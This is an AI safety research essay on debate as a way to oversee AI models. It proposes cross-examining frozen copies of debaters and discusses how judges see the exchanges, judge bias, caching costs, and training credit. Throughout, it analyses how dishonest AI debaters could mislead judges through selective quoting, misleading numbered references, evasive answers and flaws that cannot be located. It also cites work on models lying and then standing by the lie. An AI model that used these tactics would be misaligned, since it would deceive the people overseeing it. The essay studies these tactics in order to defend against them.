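Policy debaters may not introduce new arguments in rebuttals, which prevents them from saving a surprise for a speech the other side cannot answer. An examiner with a damaging exchange is also tempted to hold it back. The 2019 rules partly deal with this because objections follow arguments in every round, so the opponent can respond to a quoted answer even in the last round. In a free-form debate, operators would need to require examiners to show an exchange before the final turn.

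Many human debaters also get around time limits by reading their speeches at about 300 words a minute to fit in more arguments. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* raises the possibility that models with a token budget would switch to compressed language that people don't use. Character limits create the same incentive, so an answer that the judge cannot read should count as no answer.

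Two former competitive debaters who have since worked on AI debate replied that we can learn more from human debate formats about how debate fails than about how to make it work. One noted that debaters speak quickly and misuse buzzwords because judges reward both, and that extra roles and rules would make training by self-play harder to analyze.

Letting debaters pay for extra rounds, an option described in 2020, has been suggested as a remedy for late surprises. A debater faced with an outrageous final claim could pay for another round to answer it. In a debate with cross-examination, a debater could also pay for a round to explain an answer that the examiner had quoted misleadingly.

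## How judges are shown the exchanges

In the 2019 design, Barnes and colleagues placed the questioning between the debaters' arguments and their objections, in a side channel that the debaters can read but the judge cannot. In the primes debate, the honest debater gets its definition of "between 5 and 10" in this channel and can later choose whether to quote it to the judge.

At the end, the judge gets a single document with the transcript of every round and decides who won the last round. Each transcript contains both sides' claims, arguments and objections. If the examiner quotes an exchange, it appears where the examiner's argument would have been, with a label naming the debater the examiner questioned.

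The examiner gives up its argument to make room for the exchange. An argument is limited to 250 characters, while a question and its answer can take up to 400. The informal outline in the same write-up treats an exchange as part of an argument. If it counted toward the argument's limit, the examiner would have to shorten any exchange over 250 characters, and the judge would read the examiner's version of the opponent's words. Under the detailed rules, the examiner shows the exchange in full and can still use its objections, which have a separate 250-character limit, to explain why the answer matters.

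### Numbers that stand for exact words

The judge can also trust the numbers that debaters use to refer to earlier text. The match between numbers and text works in both directions, so a debater can also write out the words a number refers to. When the debaters are models, a program can fill in those words from the log.

Replacing text with numbers shortens an argument but doesn't save the judge reading time. The write-up's example, "(3) implies (4) displaces more water than (5)", has 45 characters. If each number stands for 80 characters, the full sentence has 276, which is over the limit for a whole argument. The judge's copy should therefore print the full text next to the numbers.

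An accurate reference can still mislead, because the debater chooses where the passage begins and ends. For example, it could number only "displacement increases" in the statement "displacement increases if we ignore the air". Operators can prevent this by numbering whole statements themselves. They should also number exchanges, so that either debater can cite one without paraphrasing it.

### Four displays

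Suppose B puts one question to ten copies of A, and the question and answers all use their full 200 characters. Operators could show the judge the results in four ways:

| Display | What the judge reads | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Selected exchange | The question and one answer that B picked | 400 characters |
| All exchanges | The question and ten answers | 2,200 characters |
| Summary with counts | The question, a line of counts and an example of each of two answers | About 700 characters |
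| Conflicting answers side by side | The question and two answers | 600 characters |

Under the original rule, the judge sees only the exchange that B selects. This lets B show a rare mistake by A, but B can also leave out a whole question if the answers favored A. A has fewer ways to abuse this display because it doesn't choose what appears. It can still claim that the missing answers would have cleared it, and the judge can't check.

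Showing all the exchanges prevents this selection but gives both sides extra space to argue. B can put its case into a question, as in "Since air that has escaped cannot push water aside, does displacement include it?" A's copies can argue in their answers, which can run to 2,000 characters, eight times the limit for an argument. Either side can also hide a damaging answer among harmless ones.

Model judges may cope badly with the extra text. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) had models rank the arguments in online debates and found that, with plain instructions, they did best on the shortest arguments. Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning reduced the difference. Letting models debate a verdict can also make it less reliable, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests this is because redundant text adds noise and an early argument, repeated often enough,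 becomes an anchor for the rest. The complete log is better reserved for audits.

A summary with counts is short and hides no answers. A program can count answers chosen from fixed options, but a model has to compare free-text answers. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly uses a model to score whether a remark is consistent with an earlier one. Models can get such comparisons wrong. In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025), models listed discrepancies between two accounts of the same dialogue, and a manual check found that 73% of Claude Sonnet 4's judgments and 79% of a small Gemma model's were correct. Current models are probably better at this, but a single mistake could add a false contradiction to the summary or hide a real one.

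Prose summaries are riskier still. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) classifies errors in dialogue summaries, including omitted turns and mistakes about who spoke. Crediting an answer to the wrong debater could reverse the verdict.

Debaters can also manipulate the counts. B can offer two options that mean nearly the same thing, such as "the ice" and "the frozen part", so that honest copies appear to disagree. A's copies can choose one option and then take it back in their explanation.

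Showing the judge two conflicting answers side by side makes the conflict easiest to see, but it also makes the conflict look bigger than it is, because the judge can't tell whether the copies' answers split nine to one or five to five. B could also pair answers to differently worded questions. A will try to persuade the judge that the two answers are compatible.

Judges can be shown how many copies gave each answer, with a random example of each, as suggested earlier to guard against cherry-picking. This therefore works best when the copies choose from fixed options and the examples appear side by side. If all ten copies agree, the count and one example are enough. This layout, too, is based on reasoning, not experiment.

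### One exchange as the judge would see it

In the iceberg debate, the record might look like this:

| Item | What the judge sees | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Debater questioned | A (saved copies) | Operators' log |
| Original statement | Round 1, (3): "The iceberg's displacement increases, and so the water spills." | A |
| Cut point | Directly after (3), before B's objections | Operators' log |
| Question | "In (3), does displacement count the ice and the air below the waterline, or only the ice?" | B |
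| Number of asks | 10 copies, one wording | Operators' log |
| Answers | Only ice: 7. Ice and air: 3. Neither: 0. | Counted by program |
| Random example, "only ice" | "Only the ice, which sinks lower once the air is gone." | Copy of A |
| Random example, "ice and air" | "Both, because the trapped air is part of the iceberg." | Copy of A |
| Later statement | Round 2, (9): "Displacement in (3) includes the air." | A |

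The 2019 transcript would contain only the debater's name, the question and one answer. The additional rows show the judge that A's later statement matches the minority of its copies, and that B didn't get the seven answers by trying one wording after another.

### Quotations that the operators check

A debater could also invent an exchange or improve the wording of a real one. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a way to deal with this problem in debates about a text that the judge can't read. The debaters put their quotations in tags, and a program marked each one as verified if it found the same words in the text and unverified if it didn't. The search was strict, so an innocent copying error also made a quotation unverified. The judge's instructions were to trust only verified quotations. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) gave debaters and judges a similar tool in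 *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*.

Two of the sample debates in Anthropic's update show the limits of tags. One was about whether an old woman amused a character named Johnny. The winning argument quoted the same sentence, "Johnny laughed", as his reaction to two different events, and both quotations were marked as verified because the words were in the story. In the other debate, the judge had been told not to trust unverified quotations but chose an answer, possibly the right one, whose main quotation was marked as unverified.

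Operators can improve on this for frozen copies because they already have the log. B should type only the number of an exchange, and the program should insert the record. This prevents copying errors and removes the need for an "unverified" tag, which the judge might ignore. If B claims in its own words that a copy said something, the program can require a number or remove the claim.

The "Johnny laughed" example shows why the original statement and cut point should be printed with every exchange. Otherwise, B could present a genuine answer about one use of "displacement" as an answer about another.

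### Order and presentation

Who speaks first can also influence judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one AI debate about a detective story. The judges chose the true culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But the study used only four stories, and the speaking order was the same in every debate about a given story, so differences between the stories may explain part of the gap.

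Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had both debaters write at the same time because earlier work had found that taking turns can favor the second speaker. They also swapped the order in which the arguments appeared.

Kenton and colleagues found that model judges often favored the answer in one position, and more strongly in debates than in other formats. Judging in both orders doubled the cost without significantly changing average accuracy, so they concluded that randomizing the order was enough. Randomizing makes sense for training, where the bias averages out over many debates, but it doesn't protect an individual debate. If people will act on a verdict, operators should try both orders and distrust a verdict that changes with the order. The two example answers in the record should also appear in random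 order.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, lists style among the biases of model judges, along with position, length and a preference for text like their own. Operators should therefore show judges all answers in plain text, without the bold type that critics in earlier experiments used for emphasis.

An examiner may lose little by giving up an argument to show an exchange. Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect when they cut debates from three turns to one. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) also found no measurable change when they removed the rebuttals from debates about code and logic puzzles. Neither group trained its debaters, though, and trained debaters might make better use of extra turns.

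### What to tell the judge

A judge who sees the record for the first time could easily misread it. The instructions might say:

> These questions went to saved copies of debater A. Each copy had only the context A had when it made the statement shown, plus the question. Our program copied the answers from the log, so they are what the copies wrote, but they may not be true. If the answers conflict with each other or with A's later statements, ignore the conflict unless the disputed step depends on it. If the step does depend on it, judge the step by the meaning most copies gave. If the copies are then evenly split, A may not rely on that step.

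The judge needs to know about the cut point for two reasons. First, a copy that doesn't address B's objection isn't being evasive, because the objection came after the cut. Second, the copy's answer is better evidence of what A meant than A's later explanation, because by then A can choose the meaning that helps its case.

The instructions also have to make clear that an accurately quoted answer can still be false. The operators vouch for the wording, and a careless judge may take this as support for the content. Elasky and colleagues found a related problem in two of the five pairs of models they tested. When a critic joined the debate, the judges in those pairs checked the proposed answer much less often and treated the critic's view as testimony to summarize. A copy's answer looks even more like testimony, so the instructions should tell the judge to use it to establish what a word means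 and then check the step itself.

How judges handle contradictions seems to depend on what operators ask them. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) tested a model judge on explanations designed to trick it into accepting two contradictory sentences as compatible, and the judge rejected almost all of them. But in training runs from the same year, critics swayed a weak judge even after openly reversing their position. The first judge only had to answer a narrow question about two sentences, while the second had to decide a whole debate. Operators could therefore ask the judge whether the two statements conflict and whether the step depends on it before asking for a verdict.

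*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) uses a prompt that requires the judge to quote each side's exact statement on every major disagreement. Liu and colleagues also suggest giving human judges a checklist. In their study, deliberately manipulative rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side using it. Only 30% of participants correctly identified that side, and those who did were less likely to choose it.

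When an examiner quotes nothing, the judge may also not know whether the copies answered consistently or the examiner never questioned them. Barnes and colleagues had a similar problem with objections. When a debate ended because the debaters had conceded every objection, the researchers told the judge to assume that each one would probably have held up. They were "pretty sure" this assumption was wrong, because a debater with a 10% chance of winning has a reason to raise any objection with more than a 10% chance of succeeding. Operators could avoid some of the guesswork by always printing the number of questions asked.

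### Assuming that one debater is honest

The 2019 team also gave its judges a much stronger instruction. In the detailed rules, the team tells the judge that exactly one debater is trying to be helpful and make true claims. Later in the write-up, it says that "at least one" is perfectly honest and never misleads.

Both versions let the judge look for a lie instead of weighing two long arguments, which Barnes and colleagues considered much harder. If there is compelling evidence that one debater has lied, the other must be honest and should win. If both debaters agree on a claim, the judge can accept it. "At least one" is the safer wording because "exactly one" implies that there is always a liar to find, even when two honest debaters have understood a word differently.

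Barnes and colleagues knew that the assumption might be false, but defended it by considering optimal play. Suppose the judge favors an honest debater over a dishonest one more than half the time. A debater can then guarantee itself at least an even chance of winning by being honest, while any dishonest strategy loses to an honest opponent more than half the time. Optimal debaters will therefore be honest, however badly the judge handles debates between two liars.

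However, the assumption that honest debaters never mislead fits poorly with questioning copies, because a judge who believes it may treat an honest copy's mistake as proof of a lie. Agreement between the debaters is also weaker evidence than the instruction suggests, because two copies of one model may make the same mistake.

Barnes and colleagues also worried that debaters might never learn the honest strategy in training. Both debaters will say false things early on, and if the judge rewards only perfect honesty, a debater gains nothing by becoming somewhat more honest.

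A commenter on the write-up replied that the debater who lies more often will usually be caught first. This provides a training signal, but a weaker one when both debaters lie often. Suppose the first debater caught loses, with a coin flip if both are caught in the same round. If the judge catches one debater in 30% of rounds and the other in 20%, the more honest debater wins 61% of debates. At 90% and 80%, it wins only 55%. The commenter added that much depends on whether judges reward debaters for being right about irrelevant details.

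For training, a milder instruction seems better. Operators could tell the judge that either debater may make mistakes, and that a contradiction counts only against the step that depends on it. The judge may then reject A's argument without having much reason to believe B's answer. The agenda behind Anthropic's 2023 experiments allows for this by letting debates end undecided when neither side makes a complete case. The speaker in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* also wants judges to be confident only when they have a fully satisfactory reason, even if one debater clearly performed better.

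An undecided debate still needs a score. If each side gets half a point, a debater that expects to lose has a reason to confuse the judge. If neither side gets anything, one debater's gain no longer equals the other's loss, and examiners have less incentive to keep questions neutral.

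## Added computing cost

Every question to a frozen copy takes at least one extra model call, and most of the text in that call is text the model has already processed. To answer a 50-token question, the copy has to process its whole snapshot again, which may be thousands of tokens long.

### A cost formula

Providers charge by the token, and they charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads. For one question to one copy:

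cost = (s × S) + (i × q) + o × (r + a) + (t × T) + o × (e + q)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | Tokens in the snapshot, including saved private reasoning |
| q | Tokens in the question |
| r, a | Tokens in the copy's new private reasoning and in its answer |
| T | Tokens in the current transcript, which the examiner reads |
| e | Tokens in the examiner's private reasoning |
| i, o | Prices of ordinary input and output |
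| s, t | Prices of reading the snapshot and the transcript, which fall well below i if the server still has its earlier work on them |

The first three terms cover the computing done by the copy, and the last two cover the examiner's. If ten copies get the same question, the copy's terms count ten times and the examiner's only once. Using a neutral model to rewrite the question adds one more call.

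Take a snapshot of 1,750 tokens, with 50 tokens each for the question and the answer. At the prices for Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a thousand copies would cost:

| Term | Ordinary price | Snapshot already stored |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | $7.00 | $0.35 |
| Question | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Answer | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| **Total without reasoning** | **$8.20** | **$1.55** |
| 2,000 tokens of reasoning per copy | $40.00 | $40.00 |
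| **Total with reasoning** | **$48.20** | **$41.55** |

When the copies give short answers, the snapshot makes up 85% of the ordinary cost, and storing it saves most of the money. When they reason at length, reasoning makes up most of the cost, and storing the snapshot saves only 14%. Output costs five times as much as input on every Claude model, so the reasoning costs more than an unstored snapshot once it is more than a fifth as long, which here means more than 350 tokens. Opus 5.5 always reasons before it answers, so its operators can't lower the cost by turning reasoning off.

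Where a model allows it, switching reasoning off saves money but may lower answer quality. Arcadia Alignment did this in its sampling experiments, which still cost about $500 per problem, or just under one cent per call. Critics that could not reason first often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, which made the judge suspicious. An honest copy answering without reasoning might likewise give a careless definition that the examiner can quote against it.

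### How prefix caching works

Prefix caching lets a server reuse its work when several inputs begin with the same text. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains how one open-source program for running language models does this:

1. The first time the model reads the snapshot, it computes a set of intermediate values for each token, which it uses to refer back to that token later. The server stores these values.
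2. The program divides the text into blocks. It labels each full block with a code computed from the block's own tokens and the label of the block before it.
3. When a copy's input arrives, the program computes the labels from the top and reuses the stored values for as long as the labels match.
4. From the first mismatch onward, the model computes everything again.

With blocks of 16 tokens, a 1,750-token snapshot fills 109 blocks and leaves 6 tokens over. Adding a 50-token question at the end doesn't change the blocks' labels, so the model processes only 56 tokens instead of 1,800.

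Changing a word in the instructions at the top changes the first label and therefore every label after it, so the program finds no match even though the rest of the snapshot is the same. The old values would be wrong anyway, because each token's values depend on all the tokens before it.

Caching works well for snapshots because each of a debater's snapshots begins with the previous one. Suppose debater A makes 20 statements and its context grows by 500 tokens each time. Without caching, running one copy per statement would require processing 105,000 tokens in total, although A's final log has only 10,000. With caching, the server processes only the last 500 tokens of each new snapshot, as long as it still has the earlier tokens cached.

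Some settings also count as part of the prefix. On Claude models, changing the tool descriptions discards all the stored work, and changing the rule for when the model may use tools discards the work on the messages. An operator who blocks tool calls with that rule therefore pays to process the debate again for the first copy. The operator can avoid this cost by leaving the rule unchanged and refusing to run any tool call the copy makes. For its own models, OpenAI recommends keeping the tool descriptions and setting the tool choice to "none", which preserves the stored work.

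The operator should mark the end of the reusable text directly after the snapshot. If the marker comes after the question, ten copies with the same wording can share the stored computation, but copies that get the options in the opposite order can't.

### Current prices and expiry

Providers give a large discount each time someone reuses a stored prefix, though some charge extra to store it. The table applies the formula to ten copies of one debater, excluding the examiner. The cost of the first copy includes any charge for storing the snapshot, and the other nine reuse it. The prices come from Anthropic, OpenAI's *Pricing* (September 2026) and Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*, which covers a service for training open models.

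| Model | Input | Stored input | Output | Ten short answers | With 2,000 tokens of reasoning each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | 4.5¢ | 84¢ |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | 2.4¢ | 42¢ |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | 0.07¢ | 1.1¢ |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 | 6.8¢ | 107¢ |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | $0.45 | $0.09 | $1.335 | 0.3¢ | 3¢ |

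The first three price columns are per million tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic's *Claude Platform* both charge half price for batches of requests that don't need immediate answers. This suits an experiment in which hundreds of debates reach the questioning stage together, but not a single debate whose examiner needs the answers before continuing.

A snapshot must have at least 512 tokens on current Claude models, or 1,024 on GPT-5.6 and later, to qualify for the discount. The opening of the iceberg debate might be shorter than both minimums. OpenAI calculates that lengthening a prefix of at least 221 tokens to 1,024 saves money over ten requests. In a debate, the added text would have to be in the debater's instructions from the start, or the copy would no longer match its debater.

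Stored work also expires. Anthropic keeps it for five minutes by default, counted from the start of the latest request that used it, and OpenAI keeps it for at least 30 minutes. If the examiner asks later than that, the copy loses nothing, but the model has to read the snapshot from the beginning and the operator pays to store the work again. On Opus 5.5, storing it again costs 25 times as much as reusing it.

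Operators can pay more to store a snapshot for longer, which means an hour on Claude and 12 hours on OpenAI's models. On Opus 5.5, storage costs $8 per million tokens for an hour, compared with $5 for five minutes. If the alternative is to store the snapshot for five minutes and store it again when a question arrives, the extra $3 saves money only when the chance of a question after the first five minutes but within the hour is above 62%. Most statements in a debate will probably never face a question, so paying for longer storage for all of them would waste money.

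On an operator's own server, memory limits how much stored work the server can keep. vLLM first removes the stored blocks that have gone unused longest, and within one finished request it starts with the last blocks. *Session-Aware Radix Cache* describes a way for SGLang, another open-source program, to protect the stored work of active conversations, but the server may still remove that work if it can't free enough memory elsewhere.

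### Ten questions in a real training run

The July 2026 training runs on competition mathematics serve as an example because the researchers published their token counts and prices. Each training step had 512 debates. Each debate used about 10,000 input tokens and 4,500 generated tokens, and the trainer then processed about 8,000 tokens to update the model. At $0.12, $0.30 and $0.36 per million tokens for input, generation and training, a step costs $2.78. The researchers rounded their figures and estimated about $2.50.

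The following estimate is calculated, not measured. It adds ten questions to each debate, all about one statement, with a 1,750-token snapshot and 50 tokens for each question and each answer. It assumes that stored input costs a fifth of the ordinary price, as it does on most Thinking Machines models, and that the first copy in each debate is charged at the full price.

| Added per training step | Without caching | With caching |
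|---|---|---|
| Copies read the snapshot | 107.5¢ | 30.1¢ |
| Copies read the questions | 3.1¢ | 3.1¢ |
| Copies write the answers | 7.7¢ | 7.7¢ |
| **Total** | **$1.18** | **$0.41** |
| **Increase over $2.50** | **47%** | **16%** |

The examiner would add another 23 cents per step if it read a 2,500-token transcript and wrote all ten questions in one turn, which would raise the increases to 57% and 26%. Letting each copy reason for 768 tokens, the limit for each piece of text in those runs, would add a further $1.18.

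A run of 100 steps cost about $250, so 12 runs cost about $3,000. Cross-examination would raise that to roughly $3,500 with cached copies, or $4,400 without caching. Caching would also make the original debates cheaper, so the added cost would be a slightly larger percentage of their cost than it is here.

In June 2026, Thinking Machines retired the Qwen model used in these runs. At the prices for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer model of similar size, the same step would cost about $10.20, about four times as much as before. The copies would add 44% without caching or 16% with it, nearly the same proportions as before.

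### Asking in parallel

Copies can't communicate, so they can all answer at the same time. But if ten requests are sent at the same instant, none can read from the cache, because Anthropic makes a stored prefix available only once the first response has started. Anthropic would then charge the storage price of 1.25 times ordinary input for all ten, so the snapshot would cost as much as 12.5 ordinary readings. Sending one request first and the other nine when its response begins reduces the cost to 1.7 ordinary readings on Opus 5.5.

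Operators can also store the snapshot while the examiner is still writing its question, because Anthropic and OpenAI both accept requests that load a prefix without generating output. They could then send the question to all ten copies together. The loading request contains only text from before the cut, so it leaks nothing from after it.

The time this saves depends on the length of the answers. Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude* reports that, at the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 10,000-token prompt took 1.6 seconds to produce its first token without caching and 1.1 seconds with it. If the rest of a short answer took one more second, ten copies run in sequence without caching would take 26 seconds, while one copy followed by nine in parallel would take about 4. With models that reason before answering, the wait lasts until the slowest copy finishes.

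Not all questions can be asked in parallel, because a follow-up has to wait for the answer it follows. OpenAI also warns that above 15 requests a minute, some may go to machines that don't have the stored prefix, so two batches of ten questions in one minute could lose part of the discount.

Starting with three of the ten copies, as suggested earlier, usually saves money but adds a second wait if those three disagree. For an honest debater whose copies err 5% of the time, the first three agree in 86% of cases, so an average of four copies are needed instead of ten. For a debater evenly split between two meanings, the average is just over eight.

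### Which tokens training rewards

Reinforcement learning makes the text a model wrote more likely if it led to a better result than expected, and less likely if it led to a worse one. Text that the model only read gets no reward of its own. This rule is simple to apply to the debaters' statements and the examiner's questions, because each debater receives a score at the end. The copy's answers are harder to classify as written or read, because the copy is the same model as its debater but wrote them outside the debate.

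One option is to leave the copies' answers out of training. Training still rewards clear statements, because the debater loses when its copies contradict it. But the copies get no direct training in answering, so their answers may stay careless or wordy.

The other option is to give each answer its debater's score. This is closer to the formal argument, where the copies are on the same side as their debater and try to win. But if evasion and looking for hints about the target win debates, this option also directly trains the copies to do both.

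Training on the answers is also expensive, because the trainer has to process the snapshot again with each answer, and Thinking Machines' caching discount applies to generating text but not to training. In the July example, training on all ten answers would add $3.41 per step, more than the entire step originally cost. Training on one answer from each debate would add $0.34.

The trainer should choose that one answer at random. If it uses only the answers that the examiner quotes, most of them will hurt the debater, and the debater will get no credit for consistent answers that gave the examiner nothing to quote.

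Operators also have to divide credit between the statement and the answer. Suppose A wins 50% of its debates on a question. After one vague statement it wins only 30% on average, but 60% when the judge sees a particular answer from one of its copies. The statement should then receive −0.2 (30% minus 50%) and the answer +0.3 (60% minus 30%). If both instead received the total of +0.1 (60% minus 50%), training would encourage the vague statement because a copy's answer made up for it.

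To measure these numbers, operators need verdicts on the same debate with different answers shown. This requires more calls to the judge and sometimes new later rounds. *MADA-RL* (2026) uses a similar counterfactual comparison to train critics, but its agents cooperate on an answer instead of arguing opposite sides.

*MARSHAL* (2025) trains language models by having them play games against themselves. It gives rewards for each turn and compares each role's rewards only with that role's average, because some roles are easier to win from. In a debate with copies, the debater, the examiner and the copy would each need a separate average, and any penalty for asking questions would apply to the examiner's turn.

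When the judge receives a single summary of the answers from all ten copies from one snapshot, every copy gets the same score. If the average covers only those ten copies, each score equals the average and the copies provide no training signal. In that case, the average should cover copies from several debates about the same question. The July runs had eight debates per question, which would be enough.

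The best first experiment is probably to leave the copies' answers out of training, then repeat the run with one randomly chosen answer per debate included. Comparing the two runs would show whether training on answers makes the copies clearer or more evasive. If a neutral model rewrites the questions, it should get no reward from the debate, or it will learn to help whichever side its score depends on. These recommendations are based on reasoning alone.

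### Keeping the matching version

A copy has to run on the weights that produced the statement being questioned, which is easy when all 512 debates and their questioning end before the trainer updates the model. Some systems save time by updating the model while debates are still running, so their operators have to either keep the old weights until the questioning ends or drop the unfinished exchanges.

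The cache can mix two versions of a debater without anyone noticing, because its labels come from the text, which a weight update doesn't change. PyTorch warns that stored prefixes go stale when the weights change. A copy that combined old stored values with new weights would match neither the debater that made the statement nor the current one.

Serving programs handle this in different ways. By default, SGLang empties the cache when it loads new weights. It can also report which version produced each part of an output and whether any reused prefix came from older weights. PSRL's *KV Cache Management* describes a setting that marks stored work with the model version and skips out-of-date work. vLLM includes the adapter's identity in its block labels, so copies with different adapters (small sets of trained weights added to a fixed model) never share stored work.

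### Computing cost and judge time

Questioning outside the main debate uses more computing to save the judge's attention, which is usually worthwhile when the judge is human. If a judge costs $60 an hour and reads 240 words a minute, reading one question and ten full-length answers takes about a minute and a half and costs $1.50. Reading the 700-character summary takes half a minute and costs 50 cents. Producing the ten answers with Opus 5.5, at 2,000 tokens of reasoning each, costs 42 cents, and the judge spends no time on answers that the examiner never shows.

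A model judge can cost far less than the debaters. Arcadia Alignment spent about $3 per problem on judging, compared with $500 on the debaters, because its small judge replied with a single token. When judging is that cheap, keeping exchanges out of the transcript saves almost no money. The reason to do it is that extra text can mislead the judge.

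## What has been tried with people and with language models

Researchers at OpenAI tried cross-examination with human debaters in 2019 and thought it helped, but they published no figures. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have let a language model debater question a restored copy of its opponent. Several experiments have tested parts of the idea, such as having one model question another or returning a model to an earlier point in a conversation.

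### Physics debates between people

Barnes and colleagues originally planned a statistical comparison. Debaters would take turns writing up to 350 characters, and workers hired through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk would judge. The researchers would compare judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. But the workers hurried, and debates still failed when the judges were smart, motivated people who spent about an hour on each one and could talk to the debaters.

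The team then aimed instead for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. This target took less time to check than a difference between averages, so the team could change the rules more often. But the trials had no control group, so even if judges had reached 90%, nobody could have said how much of the improvement came from cross-examination and how much from the other new rules.

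Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful reasoning but little mathematics. One is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts. The team wanted questions that attentive judges often get wrong and debaters reliably get right, with one clear answer and no single decisive argument for it. Such questions were hard to find. Videos show what the springs do in a puzzle about slinkies, but neither the debaters nor the researchers could find a convincing explanation. Several other questions had a reasonable case for a second answer, which the researchers noticed only when they tried to argue for it.

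### Two stand-ins for a copied person

A person cannot unhear an argument, so Barnes and colleagues designed two substitutes. One is to replay the debate from an earlier round. For example, debater A claims that an iceberg's displacement increases and the water spills, and debater B attacks the claim that it spills. B then asks whether "displacement" counts the air, and is surprised when A answers "ice and air". The debate returns to the round in which A made the claim. A confirms the answer, and B can attack the claimed increase in displacement instead.

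A still remembers the first attempt and can choose the answer that would have won it. But that answer stays fixed while B chooses again, so it may no longer help A. If a debate ends without another replay, B has correctly predicted every answer it wanted to use, which works much as if A had committed to those answers at the start. The method depends on the debaters acting in good faith, because one who is losing could keep asking for replays.

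The other substitute is the test for teams of two described earlier, which the researchers had not tried when they published the rules. A's partner, who has read only the debate up to the disputed statement, answers the same question as A, and B's partner, who has read everything, guesses who gave which answer. A's partner really doesn't know what was said later, but is a different person from A and may innocently misunderstand A's words.

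A commenter on the write-up pointed out that a challenge also lets a team share the later context with its second member, so a team in trouble might call one just to get help. If the rules allowed only one challenge per debate, a dishonest team could use it up early.

### What the human trials found

Barnes and colleagues wrote that cross-examination "seems to help in practice" and looked promising in several examples. They did not report the number of debates or the accuracy with and without cross-examination. They also designed the rules and tested them mostly on one another, which helps find failures quickly but is a poor way to estimate how often a rule works.

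In at least one debate, Beth Barnes played both sides of a question about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She was confident that, without friction, both had to squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther, and she could not find the mistake when she argued the honest side. Questioning a copy could not have helped, since the copy would have known no more than she did. One person playing both sides can predict every answer, as the formal argument requires, but such a debate does not test whether questioning catches an opponent off guard.

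By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano listed cross-examination as their solution to ambiguity and had moved on to arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying. The debater starts with a wrong answer and picks a related claim that has about a 50% chance of being true. The debater argues that the claim is true and that it supports the answer, then defends that claim with another one in the same way. After five rounds, the chance that all five claims are false is about 1 in 32, so the debater is probably defending something true by then, and the mistake lies earlier in the argument.

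Honest arguments were also hard to judge. Two of them already had about 30 claims each when less than half written out, and judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to favor the honest side. Neither write-up reports how close judges came to the 90% target.

### One model examines another's claim

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) uses cross-examination to find factual errors. A model makes a claim, such as that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. An examiner, often the same model with different instructions, asks questions about the claim and may ask follow-up questions for up to five turns. The examiner also acts as the judge, deciding at the end whether the claim is correct.

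When GPT-3 examined its own claims on four sets of trivia questions, it rejected 65% to 70% of the false ones, and 71% to 82% of the claims it rejected were false. Asking the model whether it was sure caught only 18% to 23% of the false claims.

The questioned model could see its claim and all the earlier questions and answers, so it could make each answer fit the previous ones. No debate had followed the claim, so there was no later argument to hide from the model. The results therefore support asking a model about its claims, but don't show whether restoring an earlier copy helps.

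Cohen and colleagues also read 96 of the examinations. In about 80% of those where the examiner accepted a false claim, the questioned model had answered at least one question wrongly. For example, a model that claimed an octahedron has eight corners, when it has six, repeated the error when the examiner asked about it. Ten frozen copies with the same false belief would give the same wrong answer, so the examiner would have no contradiction to quote.

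In their results, repeating the questioning probably helped more than extending it with follow-up questions. On one set of questions, leaving out the follow-ups lowered GPT-3's F1 score, which combines the two percentages above, from 78.0 to 68.3, but the 78.0 came from a majority vote over three examinations. A single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5. On the other three sets, follow-ups added between 0.4 and 3.9 points to a single examination, and voting over three added 4 to 5 more. This is mild support for spending a budget on several copies and allowing only one follow-up.

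### Returning a model to the moment of a lie

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, restored models to an earlier point in a conversation. They had models lie in answer to questions the models normally answered correctly. After a lie, they asked a yes-or-no question, recorded the answer, and reset the conversation to the point just after the lie before asking the next question. Each answer thus came from a fresh copy given only the conversation through the lie and one yes-or-no question. They did this to keep the answers from influencing one another.

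The 48 questions were the same for every lie, and many were unrelated to it. One asked whether it is ever wrong to lie, and another asked the model to pick randomly between yes and no. A simple statistical program learned to estimate from the pattern of answers how likely the model was to have just lied. The program was trained only on lies by GPT-3.5, but it also worked on other models and on lies told in simulated sales conversations.

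When Pacchiardi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 follow-up questions about a lie, it stood by the lie more than 80% of the time, without instructions to do so. The figure was above 90% when the model had first reasoned privately about lying. This result matters for debate, although the copies were not debaters and no opponent had attacked the lie before the questions began.

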